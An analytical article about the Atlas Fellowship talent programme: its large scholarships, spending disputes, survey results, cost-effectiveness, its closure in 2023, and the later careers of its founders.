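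The objection has some force, but the poll could mislead even if every fellow answered honestly. Almost anyone who pays for college would have fewer loans or more choice with a full scholarship, including people from fairly comfortable families. The poll also covered only about half of the fellows. Still, it makes it unlikely that most fellows had parents who would pay for everything, so on this evidence the friends were right about a minority. At least 16 fellows already had their college costs covered by their parents or by another scholarship.

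Selection could still have favoured privileged students. Four of the first fellows attended the same British private school, according to its magazine. Three had heard of Atlas from a member of staff responsible for studies, and one from a languages teacher after taking part in a linguistics olympiad. This is a single case, and the magazine doesn't mention the families' incomes, but students are much more likely to hear of Atlas this way at a school whose teachers look out for such opportunities.

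How much this matters depends on what Atlas meant by talent search. The post's author took it to mean finding poor or overlooked students. Two readers had never associated the term with poverty, although one of them found that meaning near the top of a web search. If Atlas wanted the most able students, wealth was no reason to turn anyone away. One commenter argued that the large prize was justified because a small one would not attract rich applicants. But students who don't need money may come for the teaching and the other students, as they do at SPARC, and then the scholarship adds little.

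A stronger objection is that Atlas may have found students whom others had already found. It recruited partly through olympiad communities, and many programmes already compete for able students at good schools. One finalist suggested offering perhaps $20,000 in India, China, South America and much of Africa, and $10,000 in richer countries such as the United States and Britain. This would have cost less and put more of the money where it changes a student's options most.

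### Furniture, budgets and conflicts of interest

Atlas was accused of spending $10,000 on a coffee table. The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied that it had cost about $2,200. The table was also a moving sculpture, in which a magnet pulls a ball through sand to draw patterns. Vollmer had thought the purchase excessive. Lightcone had bought the table from Atlas at its listing price, so Atlas lost nothing on it.

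Readers then debated whether any coffee table is worth $2,200, which is less than a twentieth of one scholarship. Lightcone's head thought this one helped conversation, and a sceptic thought a table for a few hundred dollars would have done the same.

The post also repeated rumours that Atlas was careless about budgets and kept no record of its equipment, so that a stolen laptop might go unnoticed. A visitor had found the storerooms reasonably well stocked, but that doesn't show whether anyone kept a list. Lightcone's head defended a relaxed attitude to budgets, citing the renovation of a hotel. Contractors had been checking every decision with staff, which took up time worth more than the money it saved. Lightcone therefore told them to ask only about purchases above $15,000, and went somewhat over budget as a result. The argument may hold for furniture, but it can't justify the size of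 the scholarship, because halving that would have saved $2.5 million and taken the staff very little time.

Another complaint was that Atlas had paid for a workshop for LessWrong readers. The workshop's public announcement acknowledged this funding. Only Open Philanthropy's later grants were for general support, which Atlas could spend as it chose, and it is unclear which money paid for the workshop.

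The post also asked whether the Open Philanthropy employee who investigated the first grant had a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's communications officer replied that the investigator had followed the organisation's relationship disclosure policy, and that decision-makers there had reviewed the disclosure and approved the investigator's continued work on the grant.

The post claimed that one fellow also held an Open Philanthropy scholarship without qualifying for it. The forum's moderators removed the links that identified the fellow and wrote that the claim was probably misleading. Open Philanthropy had offered the scholarship on condition that the fellow attend a university abroad, and the fellow said they had not done so and had received no money.

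Vollmer decided not to answer the post. He wrote that it had done too much collateral damage, by leaking documents, accusing a student and harming former staff, and that he didn't want to encourage this. He added that he liked thoughtful critiques and was in principle interested in receiving and answering them. His reason is understandable, but his decision left the post's sensible questions unanswered. Atlas could have explained separately why it had chosen $50,000.

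### How long to wait for results

Many defenders asked for patience. They appealed to hits-based giving, the practice of funding many risky projects in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. Most such projects look wasteful at first, and a funder who stops each one early will never get a hit. The junior counsellor, replying to the February 2023 post, thought it would take another 5 to 10 years, or possibly a little less, before anyone could judge Atlas. A commenter in 2022 had suggested looking at what the fellows achieved over the next decade.

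The timescale is reasonable for careers, but little use to a funder who must decide within months whether to pay for another year. Atlas also chose students who were likely to do well without it, so a list of impressive careers in 2033 will be weak evidence of what the programme caused. A better test would compare fellows with the finalists who only just missed a place, who received $1,000 and were presumably almost as able.

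Vollmer set an earlier date. In a Manifold question, *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*, he asked whether at least 20 of the roughly 230 fellows from both years would meet that description on 1 October 2024. A project had to address a large-scale problem, take up a significant amount of the fellow's time and show visible recent progress. Research had to be at least as good as one would expect from an above-average MIT undergraduate. Studying a hard subject in order to work on such a problem later did not count, which excluded much of what a 19-year-old can sensibly do. Before the deadline, Vollmer estimated the number at between two and seven, though he had not tried hard to count.

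## What the results showed and why the programme closed

Atlas published survey results from its first fellows in April 2023, when it called for applications for the second year. The results were encouraging, but they covered fellows' feelings about the programme and their descriptions of their own habits, and included little about what they had done since.

### The survey results for 2022

Atlas announced 111 participants but reported 106 students in its tax return, according to Cause IQ. They attended four sessions in Berkeley and one in Britain, each with 8 to 31 students. Perhaps five fellows accepted the scholarship but did not attend a session.

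In anonymous surveys right after the programme and again several months later, fellows gave Atlas 9 out of 10 for overall satisfaction and for how likely they were to recommend it to friends. Over 80 percent of fellows responded.

With that response rate, the missing answers can't have mattered much. If the 89 fellows who answered averaged 9 and the other 22 had all answered 5, the average for the whole group would still have been about 8.2. The second survey also makes it unlikely that the first ratings only reflected a good mood at the end of camp. The fellows almost certainly liked Atlas, but a teenager who has just received $50,000 and a free trip has good reasons to like it even without learning anything. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of what someone will do five years later.

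Atlas also asked fellows how often they used certain reasoning techniques in everyday life. These included noticing confusion (seeing that something doesn't fit one's beliefs), adjusting credences (changing how probable one thinks a claim is) and finding cruxes (looking for the belief that a disagreement depends on). The median fellow reported using such techniques about once a month before the programme and about once a week several months after it.

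This is closer to what Atlas was trying to teach, and the survey from before the programme provides a baseline. But the programme also taught the vocabulary. A student who had always asked friends "what would change your mind?" might not have counted this as finding a crux until an instructor called it that. Such a student would report an increase without any change in behaviour. Fellows also knew which answer the staff hoped for, although anonymity should have reduced the temptation to give it. Even a real increase wouldn't show that fellows made better decisions.

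Atlas could have tested this more directly by giving fellows new puzzles, like the one about genes, before and after the summer. It could also have asked them to estimate the probabilities of a few dozen future events and checked whether the events they called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time.

Vollmer's impression was that the programme had been "fairly transformative" for about 30 percent of the fellows. Some had greatly sped up their learning in computer science, mathematics or AI safety. Others had gained the confidence to build something or said that adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time, and some had made lasting friends. All of these are good for a 17-year-old, but a funder that wants more people working on global catastrophes would value some of them much more than others.

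### What a transformed fellow cost

Thirty percent of 111 is about 33 people. If each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, as the programme's critic estimated, each of these cases cost roughly $270,000 to $300,000. This figure is only an illustration, since it divides one rough estimate by another.

Judging by the accounts, the critic's figure was a little high. Siviq lists revised expenses of $8.11 million for 2022, or about $73,000 for each of 111 fellows, which would put the cost per case at about $240,000. Atlas first reported only $3.53 million, apparently because it left out scholarships it had promised but not yet paid. The true cost per fellow may be higher than $73,000 if the Centre for Effective Altruism paid some of the bills.

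The other half of the calculation is much less certain. Some of the 33 would probably have had a similar experience elsewhere, for instance at SPARC or in their first year of university, but Atlas had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many. If it was a third of them, the critic's figures imply a cost of $400,000 to $450,000 for each case that Atlas caused.

### How Atlas could have measured its effect

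Atlas could have compared fellows with the finalists who narrowly missed a place by sending both groups the same survey each year, asking what they were studying, what they had built and what they planned to work on. It was already paying the finalists, so it had their addresses and some goodwill.

A lottery would have been better still. Atlas could have admitted its 60 favourite applicants outright and then picked 40 more at random from the next 80. Only chance would have separated the 40 chosen from the 40 not chosen, so any large difference between the two groups later would have been due to the fellowship.

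Groups of 40 are small, though. If about 30 percent of each group would do ambitious work anyway, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be luck. Detecting a modest effect would take several years of such lotteries. If the value of Atlas lay entirely in one or two extraordinary people, as its defenders often argued, a lottery probably wouldn't detect it. That makes hits-based giving hard to evaluate, but it doesn't excuse the lack of a comparison for things that should show up in many fellows, such as better reasoning.

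Neither design would separate the effect of the money from that of the summer programme, since unsuccessful applicants got neither. The cut in the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000 allowed a rough comparison. If the second group did as well as the first, the extra $40,000 probably added little. Atlas does not seem to have published any survey results for 2023.

### The second summer

The 2023 programme did take place. According to Intellispect, Atlas held three sessions of 9 to 11 days in Berkeley, with 88 students in all. It awarded scholarships to 99 fellows and smaller ones to 134 finalists, so at least 11 fellows did not attend. (The 111 fellows of 2022, these 99 and the 20 students with smaller awards in 2022 add up to 230, which may be how Vollmer arrived at that number for his question on Manifold.)

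In its tax return, Atlas described the effects of the 2023 sessions in almost the same words as the year before, and gave no measurements. It also made grants for a school attendance system, an educational platform in Indonesia and air quality monitoring in India. These look like fellows' own projects, although the return does not make that clear.

The accounts for the two years, with the revised 2022 grant total from Impala, another database of charities, compare as follows.

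| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 5 | 3 |
| Students who attended | 106 or 111 | 88 |
| Total expenses | $8.11 million | $4.46 million |
| Scholarships and other grants | $6.11 million | $1.02 million |
| All other expenses | $2.01 million | $3.43 million |
| Other expenses per student | $18,000–19,000 | $39,000 |

Atlas cut the scholarship by four-fifths, but its total cost per student fell by only about a third, to $51,000. Most costs other than the awards rose, although Atlas spent less on advertising. Premises cost $1.13 million in 2023, and Atlas recovered about a third of that by renting out space. The Centre for Effective Altruism may have covered some running costs in 2022, which would explain part of the increase. Atlas may also have taken on staff and space for a much larger programme than it ended up running.

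### The three reasons for closing

In November 2023 Vollmer told fellows, parents and supporters in a letter that Atlas would run no more programmes. He gave three reasons: funders were unlikely to pay for the growth he had wanted, the programme had achieved less than he had hoped, and he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety.

The first reason was the cost of growth. Vollmer had wanted to reach hundreds of students a year. At the 2023 cost per student, a programme for 300 would have cost about $15 million a year, more than the $13.8 million that funders had announced for Atlas in total. A larger programme would presumably have cost less per student, but the FTX Future Fund no longer existed and Open Philanthropy's latest grant was for $2 million.

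This doesn't explain why Atlas didn't continue at a smaller size. Its savings wouldn't have been enough, since it ended 2023 with about $0.8 million more than it owed, which would have covered roughly two months at that year's rate of spending. But funding for small camps was still available. In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $180,000 to SPARC, the older camp that Atlas had resembled, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC*. A cheaper Atlas without large scholarships might have found similar support, though it would have been hard to say what it added to SPARC and ESPR.

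The second reason is the most informative, because organisers rarely volunteer it. Vollmer said Atlas had helped exceptional young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". He didn't say what he had hoped for. The letter mentions a thorough evaluation of the programme's impact, which Atlas does not seem to have published.

He estimated on Manifold that two to seven fellows (1 to 3 percent) would count as working on ambitious projects. Atlas spent about $12.6 million in 2022 and 2023, or between $1.8 million and $6.3 million for each such fellow. This measure is harsh on a programme whose oldest participants were barely in their twenties, and the count left out anyone still studying for such work. Even so, 1 to 3 percent is far below 30 percent. A summer programme can change a student's life without leading, at least within two years, to the kind of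 project Vollmer was looking for.

The third reason, what else the staff could be doing, would have applied even if Atlas had been going well. It probably also reflects how soon they expected advanced AI. A 16-year-old who came to Berkeley in 2023 would normally finish a first degree in about 2029. Someone who thinks the important decisions about AI will come before then has little reason to teach teenagers in the meantime. The letter doesn't state this reasoning explicitly, but it refers to rapid advances in AI.

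The disappointing results probably mattered most in the decision to close, because they weakened the case for looking for new organisers or new money. Staff who leave can be replaced, and funders sometimes change their minds when a programme does very well. This explanation is a guess, as neither Open Philanthropy nor Atlas has published a fuller account of the decision.

### What the founders did next

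At least two of the three founders went on to work on AI. Vollmer became chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI. In early 2026 he was also helping to manage Macroscopic Ventures, a foundation and investment fund. It gave away about $30 million in 2025, partly to reduce the risk of conflict and of catastrophic misuse of AI, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. By December 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer listed Vollmer on its team page, but its chief of staff had previously run operations at Atlas.

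Von Arx joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Von Arx worked there on adversarial stress-testing, deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail. METR's *Sydney Von Arx* now describes Von Arx as a former staff member. In 2026 MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, listed Von Arx as a mentor from an organisation called Nightingale. Lin remained Atlas's unpaid treasurer, but it is unclear what else Lin did next.

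These careers fit the third reason in the letter. They also mean Atlas may so far have contributed more to AI safety through its staff than through its fellows, though the founders might have ended up in the field anyway.

### The charity and the unspent scholarships

Atlas Fellowship Inc. continued to exist after its programme closed because it still owed fellows money. It had $3.15 million in unpaid grants at the end of 2023 and $1.64 million a year later. It said in its 2024 tax return that it was still paying scholarships to fellows who asked for them. At the end of that year it had $2.17 million in cash, enough to cover everything it owed and leave about $500,000.

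By then, the rules for fellows outside the United States had become stricter than the lump-sum arrangement Atlas had described in 2022. According to Siviq's copy of the return, these fellows had to explain in advance what the money was for and send receipts within 30 days of getting it. Atlas could ask for the money back if the receipts never came.

Closing was itself expensive. Atlas spent $580,000 on premises in 2024, although it taught nobody that year, probably because it had signed a lease it could not get out of. It recovered $261,000 in rent. The remaining $319,000 would have paid for about 32 scholarships at the 2023 rate. Atlas also sold equipment for $99,000, at a loss of about $45,000.

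By then the charity had three unpaid officers: Lin, Von Arx and its president, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and writer on AI. It told the tax authorities that it had not ceased operations, and in November 2026 Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, still listed it. It is unclear how much of the scholarship money fellows have drawn since the end of 2024.

### Later evidence about the fellows

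No funder seems to have published an evaluation of Atlas, and there is no public study of what its fellows went on to do. Some fellows have described projects and changes of plan, but they are likely to be the ones for whom Atlas went well.

Keeping track of former participants is fairly easy. MATS reports that 80 percent of those who finished its programme before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security, and that 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. MATS takes adults who already want to work in the field, so its figures would be an unfair standard for Atlas, and they don't show how many participants would have entered the field without the programme. But a funder can at least see from them where people ended up. The youngest Atlas fellows could be in their first years of university in 2026, and the finalists from both years are about the same age, so someone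 with the old application records could still compare the two groups.
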